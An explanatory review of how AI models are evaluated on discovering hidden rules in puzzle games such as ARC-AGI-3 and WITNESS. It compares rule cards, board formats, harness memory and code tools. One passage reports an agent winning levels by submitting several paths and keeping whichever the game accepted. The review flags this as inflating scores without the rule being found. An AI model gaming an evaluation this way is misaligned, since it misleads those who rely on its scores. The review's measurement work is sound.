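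The model moves one cell at a time and submits the finished path. If the path breaks the rule, the game highlights the wrong cells, so different mistakes provide different evidence. The model sees the board as text, with a legend for the symbols, the coordinates of the start and goal, and the path so far. The harness also records recent attempts and the rules the model has written down. It does not let the model run code.

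A program checked that each level depended on its rule by listing every possible path and confirming that more of them were valid without the rule. Each game's levels were also chosen so that every wrong rule on a prepared list would reject a correct solution to at least one level.

The main test has 17 private games with 20 levels each. The first five levels use small grids and introduce the rule, and the later ones use larger grids and require more planning. A game ends if the model fails to solve a level within 300 actions. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model solves the first five levels in few actions compared with people.

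Ning and colleagues tested 18 models, with five runs per game. Fable 5 had the highest score, 36.4, followed by Opus 5 with 30.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 1.0. Fable 5 solved only 24% of all levels.

The ranking changed when the score covered all 20 levels. GPT-6 Astra Pro came first with 12.8, ahead of Fable 5 with 8.3, and it finished ten of its 85 games while Fable 5 finished two. Astra Pro may be better at planning on large grids once it knows a rule. The score isn't enough to confirm this, because a model reaches the larger grids only after solving all the earlier levels.

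Ning and colleagues ran the rules-given control on the first five levels of eight other games. For each game, they wrote a "rule card" describing its mechanics and winning condition. A control text of the same length gave general advice about observing and testing hypotheses but none of the game's rules. Both texts explained which action moved in which direction. The table shows the average scores over five runs per game and how many of the 40 runs cleared all five levels.

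| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rule card | Runs that cleared all levels, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 25, 30, 40 |
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 30, 34, 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 5, 6, 6 |

The control text is needed because sensible advice might help a model even if it isn't about the hidden rule. The control text raised Opus 5's score by about 4 points, and the rule card raised it by a further 34. With the card, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cleared every level in every run. They could therefore read the boards and plan the paths, and their failures without the card came from not knowing the rule.

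Qwen3.8-27B gained only one point more from the rule card than from the control text, much less than its scores varied between runs. Its main difficulty must therefore have been reading the board or using the rule. A low score can have different causes in different models. Better experiments would help Opus 5, but they would do little for Qwen3.8-27B until it could act on what it found.

However, the test may underestimate Qwen3.8-27B because Ning and colleagues turned off extended reasoning and limited each response to 8,192 tokens. On the private games, this model scored 6.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 2.1 with reasoning off. It might also make better use of a rule card if it could reason at length.

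A copy of Qwen3.8-27B trained on similar puzzles scored 20.2 with the control text and 47.7 with the rule card, even though 57% of its responses with the card contained no plan. Often this was because it had used up its tokens thinking about the rules, so the token limit may also cause a low score in a rules-given control. The limit does not explain the untrained model's result, since only 1% of that model's responses lacked a plan.

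The rule-card games may also have been easier than the private ones. Four of the eight games combined publicly documented rules from *The Witness*, so the models could have seen those rules in training. Because the test stopped after five levels, it does not show whether Opus 5 could handle the larger grids if it knew the rules.

### Knowing a rule and planning with it

In other games, even a strong model gains little from being told the rules. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which a legal move can ruin the position without warning. The models looked at screenshots and played by clicking or dragging. In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the models had to free the boards by moving the screws into empty holes. A screw moved without freeing a board takes up a hole, and the level is lost when no empty hole remains.

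Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a card explaining each game's rules, and asked it to state the rules during play. With the card, the share of rules the model stated correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. The model still left levels unsolved in 7 of the 16 sessions where it could state every rule at the end.

A player who knows that a screw needs an empty hole still has to work out what filling the last one will do. In repeated attempts at Bolt Unscrew, when one empty hole remained, about three quarters of the model's moves filled it and lost the level. In 28 of 55 such losing moves, the model had written that the move would free a board, a wrong prediction that knowing the rule did not prevent.

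The interface also made it hard to tell why a move had failed. Every move fails on a lost board, but a move can also fail because the player clicked in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 boards that were already lost. In two thirds of the runs, it attributed the failures to misplaced clicks and tried other targets. It recovered by undoing moves or restarting in 8 of the 24 runs. When told that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23 of 24. Yet none of these runs completed the level, and most of those that recovered reached another dead end.

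This result is consistent with the rule-card results for Opus 5, because the step that limits a model depends on the game as well as the model. The early WITNESS levels use small grids so that finding the rule is the main task, whereas the LongPuzzleBench games have rules that are fairly easy to learn but positions that require long plans.

Researchers can also ask a model about a rule before it acts. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents receive a rule for a computer or robot task, sometimes through a video, and answer a multiple-choice question about it. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks and 98.0% of those about robot tasks. Across all the tasks and versions of their rules, agents identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases.

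Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how well an agent understands a rule, because recognising the right description is easier than producing it. But the agents did need the rules, since without them they succeeded in at most 8.1% of computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

### What else the rule text provides

A rule text can also make a game easier by revealing more than its mechanics, as in DiG-bench, where it includes the goal. ARC Prize's replays showed models working out what an action did without understanding what it was for, and stating the winning condition would help with that. The control therefore supplies two things the player would otherwise have to discover, how the game works and what to do in it. Giving some runs only the mechanics and others only the goal would separate their effects.

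The goal is less of a problem in WITNESS. The model already knows that it must draw a path to the marked goal and submit it, so the rule card mainly adds information about which paths are valid.

The rule text may also make planning easier. A description of P-21 would presumably mention that standing on a `~` triples an effect, and reading this at the triple barrier gives the player a strong hint about what to do. Without the description, a player who had discovered the effect earlier, among dozens of other observations, would still have to recognise that it matters at the barrier. The description can also direct attention to the important symbols before the player's first move.

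Being told the rule also removes doubt about it, so the player can act on it immediately. A player who has inferred a rule may still doubt it, and may use steps to check it or keep other possibilities open.

Giving a model the rules also reduces how much it has to remember, because the useful evidence is otherwise spread over a long history of actions and observations. No Gemini 3.1 Pro run in DiG-bench lost part of its history, but Battleday and colleagues had the impression that the model played worse as the history grew. Some of its 51 additional wins may have come from having the relevant facts in one short paragraph.

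Because of these effects, the 26% estimate for *f* covers finding the goal, remembering the evidence and choosing which facts to use, as well as finding the rule. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that Gemini simply couldn't carry out the necessary moves.

A better control would give a fresh copy of the model the rule that an earlier copy had found and written down, then compare the result with a run that received the official text. If the official text helped much more, the model's own rule was probably incomplete or badly expressed. If both helped equally, the earlier copy had found what it needed and failed for another reason.

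### Reading errors in puzzles with fixed examples

Researchers first examined the effect of perception closely in puzzles with fixed examples. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the work into two stages. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so its descriptions could not reveal what the pictures had in common. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with these descriptions added.

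GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, rose from 8% to 20%. On Bongard-LOGO, where the task is to find the concept that one group of drawings shares and another lacks, it rose from 62% to 73%.

The clearest result came from ACRE, whose puzzles, like the nexiom machine, are about which objects activate a device, in this case a board. LLaVA-1.5, a small older model, answered 22% correctly from the pictures alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions, it answered 82.5% correctly, close to the 93% GPT-4o achieved from the pictures alone. Most of the gap between the two models on these puzzles therefore came from how well they read the pictures.

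The researchers also examined failed attempts and attributed about 80% of them to perception. They classified each failure by its earliest mistake, which favours that conclusion. A model that misread a picture might have failed to find the rule even if it had seen the picture correctly.

Their counts suggest that this sometimes happened. On 100 Bongard-LOGO puzzles, adding descriptions reduced perception failures from 32 to 13, but reasoning failures rose from 6 to 14. Some of the puzzles that GPT-4o had misread were evidently also hard for it to reason about. The descriptions may also have helped in other ways, such as by giving the model more text in which to work through the problem.

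In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) presented 480 simple grid puzzles either as numbers in text or as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text and 5.6% as images. People solved 73% as images.

The models also had to state the rule they were using. With images, they often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, and they had particular trouble judging the grid's size. For these puzzles, the images seem to have interfered with applying the rule more than with finding it.

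The text format created a different problem. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. The numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours, so a person looking at the picture could not have thought of this rule. The format can therefore affect which hypotheses a model considers, as well as how accurately it reads the puzzle.

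*How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) suggests a reason formats have such different effects. Text turns a two-dimensional grid into a single sequence. If a grid is 64 cells wide and written row by row, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart, although they touch on the screen. An image preserves the layout, but a vision model divides it into patches, which may not line up with the cells and can blur small details.

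### The same path puzzles as a raw grid

Ning and colleagues tested the effect of format in an interactive game. They replaced the labelled text board in WITNESS with the raw 64-by-64 pixel grid and kept the rest of the harness the same. The table shows the scores on the 17 private games.

| Model | Labelled text board | Raw grid |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 8.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
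| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 1.0 |

Opus 5 did equally well with both formats, but the other models lost at least half their scores. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 with the text board and slightly behind it with the raw grid. Both gaps were small compared with the variation between runs, so neither order is reliable, but the drop in each model's own score is much clearer.

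The text board also names the objects in the puzzle and, where relevant, lists the dots that the path must pass through and shows whether it has visited each one. A model that reads the raw grid has to discover for itself that those dots matter. Some of the difference between the formats may therefore come from hints about the rule, not only from a clearer view of the puzzle.

Poor planning seems a more likely reason than misreading the board for Qwen3.8-27B's small gain from the rule card, because the card was paired with the labelled board, which was easier to read in the format test. But the format test and the rule-card test used different games and reasoning settings, so their results cannot be combined. To separate the two causes, Ning and colleagues would need to run the same games with each board format, both with and without the card.

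### ARC-AGI-3 games without the grid

To examine the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3, Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of its public games as short strings, in the style of DiG-bench, and kept the rules hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people.

The step counts came from the best play of each game by a person and by the model, and some of the model's runs used an agent with extra tools, so the counts are weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. More importantly, the new games were not exact copies. Some ARC-AGI-3 puzzles depend on spatial relationships that a short string cannot reproduce, as Battleday and colleagues acknowledge, so the rewriting removed part of the reasoning along with the need to see a grid.

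Changing the format of an original game avoids this problem. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in different forms. Given the grid as numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given an image of the same grid, it cleared the level in 12 to 24 actions. The human reference was about 10 actions.

Beger and colleagues found the reverse with o3, which did much better with numbers than with images. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither text nor images can be assumed to be easier. Banwait's comparison was also a single trial on one level, which is too little to estimate the size of the effect.

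Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, limits models on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the evidence is that Gemini failed a harder level of the same game from screenshots alone but cleared it in six actions after receiving a written briefing. The briefing described the objects on the screen but also explained the game's mechanics, so the improvement could have come from seeing the objects correctly, knowing the rules, or both.

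Whatever difficulty the grid format causes, it did not keep GPT-6 Astra from its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

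## How memory and tools around the model change the score

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score depended on its harness, the software around the model. With a different harness, the same model scored 62.7% on the same games. A harness determines what is still in the model's context when it picks its next move and whether it can run a program first, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

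### ARC-AGI-3 and its plain harness

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games from its own studio. It published 25 as a demonstration, keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models through the model makers' servers, and keeps 55 fully private games for its annual competition.

The player can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell of the grid. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects such as keys, so the player has few clues about what to do. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who forgets what happened on level 2 may get stuck on level 5. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it.

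A model gets credit for each level it completes, and more credit if it needs few actions compared with people. Its run ends if it uses five times as many actions on a level as people typically do. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

The official harness is deliberately plain. Every model receives the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The harness provides no tools or advice on strategy.

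The foundation defends this design with an early experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that such scores partly measure the skill of the people who built the harness. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves, so on that game at least, its failure with the plain harness had some other cause.

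### Scores from March to December 2026

The table gives leading models' scores on the semi-private games. The dates from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its running list of scores. "Standard" means the plain harness. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize began reporting with GPT-6 Astra, uses memory features that the maker designed for its model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
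|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | provider adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not named |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not named |
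| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not named |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | not named |

The autumn scores probably all come from provider adapters. ARC Prize lists a single score of 99.95% for GPT-6, and Astra came near that only with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, also attributes the 100% and the 97.46% to adapters. Its second-hand figures for the standard harness are 81.2% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. If they are right, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2 points in ARC Prize's list.

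Comparing scores from different harnesses misrepresents how quickly models improved. According to Constantin, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, a smaller but still eightfold increase.

Many smaller models still score near zero. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% in November, again without naming the harness.

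### What a model loses between moves

A language model retains nothing between requests. Each time the harness requests a move, it sends the model a text, which is the model's only record of the game so far. A reasoning model then writes private reasoning, then a visible reply with its move.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways the official harness lost information. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the moves and any brief notes in the replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

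Suppose a model pushes a block around and sees a gate open. In its private reasoning, it compares three screens, rejects two explanations and concludes that the gate opens when the block touches a wall. Its visible reply contains only the next key press. On the following turn, it can see the three screens and its own moves, but not the conclusion. It has to compare the screens again and may settle on an explanation it had already rejected. At this stage, losing the conclusion mostly means extra reasoning, because the model can still see the evidence.

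When the harness drops old messages, the model loses the evidence in them. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 screens. Runs often last much longer. In one replay that ARC Prize analysed, Opus 4.7 discovered an important mechanic only at step 227. A model that has lost the screens with the gate, and wrote nothing down, can recover the rule only by repeating the experiment. That uses more actions, which lowers the score, and it may be impossible if the block is no longer there.

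Good notes would prevent both losses, and the official prompt mentions that replies carry over. But the model has to choose what to write down before it's clear what will matter. OpenAI trains its models on conversations that keep the private reasoning, so these models may also have had little training in copying conclusions into a reply.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI replaced both parts of the harness. One setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. A summary also loses detail, but it can keep an important conclusion from early in the game.

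On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings, which also cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. With the two settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The drop in token use supports OpenAI's explanation. If the model had been working out the game again before every move, keeping its earlier reasoning should let it use fewer tokens per move, and it did. OpenAI also observed more coherent strategies over time.

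OpenAI tested its own model and published only a combined result for the two settings, so the effect of each is unknown. The context limit was 175,000 tokens rather than 175,000 characters, but this made little difference because the grids use about one token per character. Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.16% because the games and the harness both differed. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

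### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

ARC Prize later ran its own comparison on the semi-private games. It tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
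| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter. It mattered a great deal with the standard harness, but more reasoning didn't always help. Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as at the low setting. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With private reasoning off, Astra may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At the low setting, it would have thought briefly in private, and the harness would have discarded that thinking.

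The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning accounts for only part of the adapter's advantage. With reasoning off, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That gain most likely comes from how the adapter handles long histories. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

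The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness partly, it seems, because it took unusually good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game. One note recorded which cell to click for each control, and another listed a planned sequence of changes, including "retract10 to2", which meant shortening the colour-10 mechanism to length 2. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. The standard-harness score therefore also measures how well a model decides what to write down, which is a useful skill for an experimenter but a different one from finding rules.

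Memory also matters for other companies' models. Ning and colleagues tested models on their WITNESS path puzzles with a stripped-down harness that lacked the record of recent attempts and the list of rules the model had written. With the same raw grid as input, Opus 5's score fell from 30.3 to 11.3, Opus 4.8's from 11.0 to 3.3, and Kimi K3's from 8.7 to zero. This harness also lacked other support, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

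### Agents that write programs

Other harnesses let the model write and run code. In the Duke harness, the model wrote Python to search its own history and retrieve the screens it needed, so it didn't have to keep them all in its context. The Duke team's later harness, PRO-LONG, stores the complete record of a game and lets the model search it in the same way. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, handles long histories by having its main agent delegate all play to helper agents, which return short written summaries.

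With code, a model can also build a working copy of the game. ARC Prize describes how Astra did this in PRO-LONG while playing `tu93`, a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with a program that found routes through the maze, then added the rules of combat, and then a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

A program that copies the game turns a vague hypothesis into an exact prediction. If it models the guards' patrols wrongly, it will put a guard in the wrong cell, and the model can then correct the program and check it against every move so far. The model can also try thousands of plans in the copy before moving in the real game, and none of those trials counts as an action. ARC Prize attributes results from PRO-LONG to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter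 nor a scratch pad.

Program-writing agents have reached very high scores on the public games. The developers of Schema report about 99%, and Prime Agent, a harness from the company Prime Intellect that revises its own methods as it plays, reached 95.5% with Opus 5. These figures are weak evidence about unfamiliar games, because anyone can study the public ones in advance. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

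The competition on private games is a harder test. The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs, won first place in a mid-competition ARC Prize round that closed on 30 June. It uses a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the conversation has to restart. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many choices, including how the team compressed and trained the model, so the files account for only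 part of it.

Even harnesses with many tools can benefit from preserving the model's reasoning. *Continual Harness* describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent that can edit its own skills and memory between moves. Karten changed the harness to rebuild the prompt only after a tool call that could change the game, so the model keeps its chain of reasoning through any analysis it does between moves.

### Code on the path puzzles

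Ning and colleagues ran Prime Agent on the 17 private WITNESS games, where they could also examine how it won each level. The scores cover the first five levels of each game.

| Set-up | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harness, no code | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Prime Agent | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| Prime Agent, without levels won by trying several paths | 55.3 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 23.5 |
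| Prime Agent, only levels won without code | 4.4 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

All four models did much better with Prime Agent. The third row leaves out levels on which a program submitted at least three candidate paths in one turn and used the game's verdict to identify the right one. This method can win a level without revealing why the path was valid. It accounts for about 13 of Opus 5's 68 points.

The last row counts only levels where the model worked out the winning moves itself. Opus 5 scored 4.4 on this measure because, when code was available, it used code on almost every level it won. The 4.4 is not an estimate of its score without code, since it scored 30.6 with the usual harness. Ning and colleagues also warn that solutions to later levels may build on programs from earlier ones, and that a program may help the model form a hypothesis as well as act on it.

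In the rule-card experiment, Opus 5 cleared all the early levels without code when it had the rules in its prompt, so planning the path was not its main difficulty. If the same is true of the private games, most of its gain from Prime Agent must have come from finding the rule more often, or from winning without finding it. A program can help find the rule by testing a proposed rule against every path the game has accepted or rejected. It can also win without the rule by listing the possible paths on a small grid and submitting the likeliest.

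The code may have helped Qwen3.8-27B in a different way. The rule card hardly helped that model, which suggests that it had trouble reading the board or applying the rule, and a program can do much of that work. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different games and reasoning settings.

The results for the Claude models are less certain than the others. The content filter often blocked Claude from continuing in Prime Agent, and Ning and colleagues stopped after two runs per game instead of five. Opus 5's gain of 37 points is still much larger than the variation between runs.

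### Why code did not help on DiG-bench

Battleday and colleagues found no such gain on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games. Opus 5 in Prime Agent, Kimi K3 in Kimi Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in PRO-LONG each did no better than the same model in the basic harness. The researchers also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, but had no runs of those models in the basic harness for comparison.

One reason may be that the basic harness already loses little memory. It keeps each model's private reasoning where the maker's interface allows it, and the games are short strings, so the whole history usually fits in the context window. The harness dropped old moves in only 6.1% of runs. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a few dozen screens could fill the context window.

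Better planning wouldn't have helped much either. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 69 of the 70 games once it had the rules, so it could evidently plan well enough without writing programs.

The two tests differ in how much a program can help the model find the rule. Every WITNESS rule concerns which paths are valid, and the model knows from the start that it must draw a path, so a program can list candidate paths before the model understands the rule. A DiG-bench rule can be almost anything. In P-21, the player has to consider whether standing on a `~` changes what another object does. Until the model thinks of that possibility, it has no reason to include it in a program. Code can speed up the search through a set of hypotheses, but the model has to come up with a set that contains the right one.

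This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly. Battleday and colleagues could also have missed a modest gain, because they used 20 games and mostly ran each one once. The $200 spending limit does not explain the result for Opus 5, since none of its Prime Agent runs reached it. A researcher could test the explanation by giving the agent a list of possible rules that includes the right one. If code then raised the score, the obstacle had been the agent's failure to think of that rule.

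### A common interface or the real product

The official ARC-AGI-3 scores use the same method for every company, which The Decoder reports was ARC Prize's answer to OpenAI's test. If every model works through the same minimal interface, a difference in score is easier to attribute to the models. Otherwise, a harness can affect scores unevenly, as in the Duke result, where one raised a model to 97.1% on one game and left it at zero on another. ARC Prize also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

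OpenAI recommends tests that retain the model's reasoning and compact long conversations, because the products people use, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, do both. The objection from the Duke result doesn't apply to these settings, because they contain nothing about the games. Noqta reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rejects harnesses made to solve it but permits general settings that are available to every customer.

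A common interface may also suit some models better than others. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, the interface may explain some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% to 7.8%. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that ARC Prize credited the lead to better reasoning. The scores were much closer on WITNESS, where both models had the same written memory, with 30.6 for Opus 5 and 23.0 for Sol. The games are different, so this is only weak evidence that the interface mattered.

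Provider adapters also make models hard to compare because each company's software works differently and outsiders can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. The highest scores are now so close to 100% that they barely separate the leading models. If Faisal's figures are correct, the standard harness still separates them by more than 30 points.

Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to label the two kinds of result and report them separately. The adapter score is the better guide to whether a model can discover hidden rules at all, because a model that works out a rule and then loses it when the software deletes its reasoning has not failed at discovery. The standard score is more useful for comparing how well models manage with a minimal notebook.

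### What to publish with a score

Reporting the result as "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" leaves out most of what a reader needs. GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% in one run on the 55 semi-private games. The run cost $18,817 and used no code tools, while OpenAI's software kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long histories.

The reasoning effort belongs with a reported score because Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on that setting. The number of runs helps readers judge how much luck could have affected the result, and ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. The cost is useful even when a policy limits it. ARC Prize's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but every Astra run in its table cost more.

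Scores should be reported with the set of games used, because the ARC Prize Foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. Its launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the official harness fit the launch paper's description.

For an agent that runs code, the publisher should also say which games the agent's builders had seen and how the agent won its levels. Prime Agent's 68.1 on WITNESS is a good measure of what Opus 5 can achieve with those tools, but a reader needs the breakdown to know that 13 of those points came from submitting several paths and keeping whichever one the game accepted.

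## What counts as success: winning, efficiency and stating the rule

A score also depends on what counts as proof that the model found the rule. Wason asked his students to state it. Other tests check whether the model can win a game that depends on the rule, or predict how the rule applies to new cases.

These measures can give different results even on Wason's triples. Suppose a student wrongly believes the rule is "keep adding the same number", and the examiner asks about 8, 10, 12, then 12, 8, 4, then 1, 4, 9. The student judges two of the three correctly, because the wrong rule and the true one give different answers only for 1, 4, 9. The student would score 67% on a prediction test but zero on a test of the stated rule. If the examiner left out 1, 4, 9, the student's prediction score would be perfect.

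A player can also win by luck. The ARC Prize Foundation ran programs that played its ARC-AGI-3 games at random for up to a million steps, and required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It allowed a higher rate on the easy opening levels, such as the first level of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 attempts. Ning and colleagues discarded 97% of the candidate levels for their WITNESS path puzzles because random play could solve them or too many paths were valid.

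### Predicting new cases

Yin and colleagues mostly score models on their predictions in Oracle, their set of 96 black boxes. In one physics box, for example, the model must predict where a moving ball will be at a time it hasn't asked about. In the puzzles, though, the model must find a hidden answer, and against a game-playing opponent its score is a share of the best possible result. Oracle's overall results therefore mix prediction with winning.

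A program can check predictions without interpreting a model's wording. But a model that has found the rule may still calculate the answer wrongly, and Yin and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on their physics boxes mainly to poor calculation. They also argue that a wrong line of reasoning will not get every test case right. That is a reason to trust a perfect score, but a score of 60% could come from a rule that is nearly right or from the right rule and bad arithmetic.

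The 19 models ran under two settings, one with 10 turns to explore and one attempt at each test case, and the other with 20 turns and two attempts. Average accuracy was more than 10% higher in the second setting on the code, circuit and puzzle boxes, and barely changed on the rest. Because turns and attempts increased together, some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than from better evidence. The model also learns after each answer whether it was right, so it can keep revising its idea of the rule during the test.

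Prediction scores show little about how a model explored. Yin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini ten turns on the circuits and ciphers but withheld every result until the last turn. The models did about as well as when they saw each result immediately, so they apparently made little use of earlier results when choosing queries. In both conditions on one circuit, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, and got none of the test cases right.

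### Rules that a model can state but not apply

An earlier experiment showed that a model's ability to state a rule can differ greatly from its ability to predict with it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 fixed sets of examples and measured both the share of new cases it got right and the share of tasks in which it got every new case right.

In one set of tasks, MiniSCAN, a model learns from 14 examples to translate commands in an invented language into sequences of actions. When GPT-4 answered directly, it translated 62% of the new commands correctly but made at least one error in every task. When it wrote down grammar rules and a conventional program applied them, up to 95% of tasks were free of errors. When Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had written, the share of error-free tasks fell from over 80% to almost zero.

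The result was the opposite on the Mini-ARC grid puzzles, where GPT-4 got 33% of cases right by answering directly but only 19% with the best method that required it to state a rule. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend heavily on pattern matching, which a model may do without being able to describe the pattern.

GPT-4 did not reason at length before answering, and the strongest current models are much better at applying rules. Opus 5 cleared every early WITNESS level once it had the rule card, which contained the official rule. This result doesn't show how well Opus 5 applies rules it has written itself.

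### Success without a stated rule

The benchmark HERO'S JOURNEY, by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), scores acting on a rule separately from stating it. It is a text adventure in which a warrior must defeat a guardian, and a hidden rule connects the guardian's traits to what the warrior needs. In one version, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and its role determines the colour. If the class is ranger and the role is berserker, the warrior needs a colossal grey weapon. In other versions, the rule adds a step to the quest, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

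The model doesn't choose its own experiments here. It reads accounts of earlier quests, which Zheng and colleagues selected so that they contain enough evidence to recover the rule, mixed with irrelevant ones. It then has to complete a new quest, and may try again after a wrong choice. Its score for action is its success rate multiplied by an efficiency term, which for a successful quest is

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

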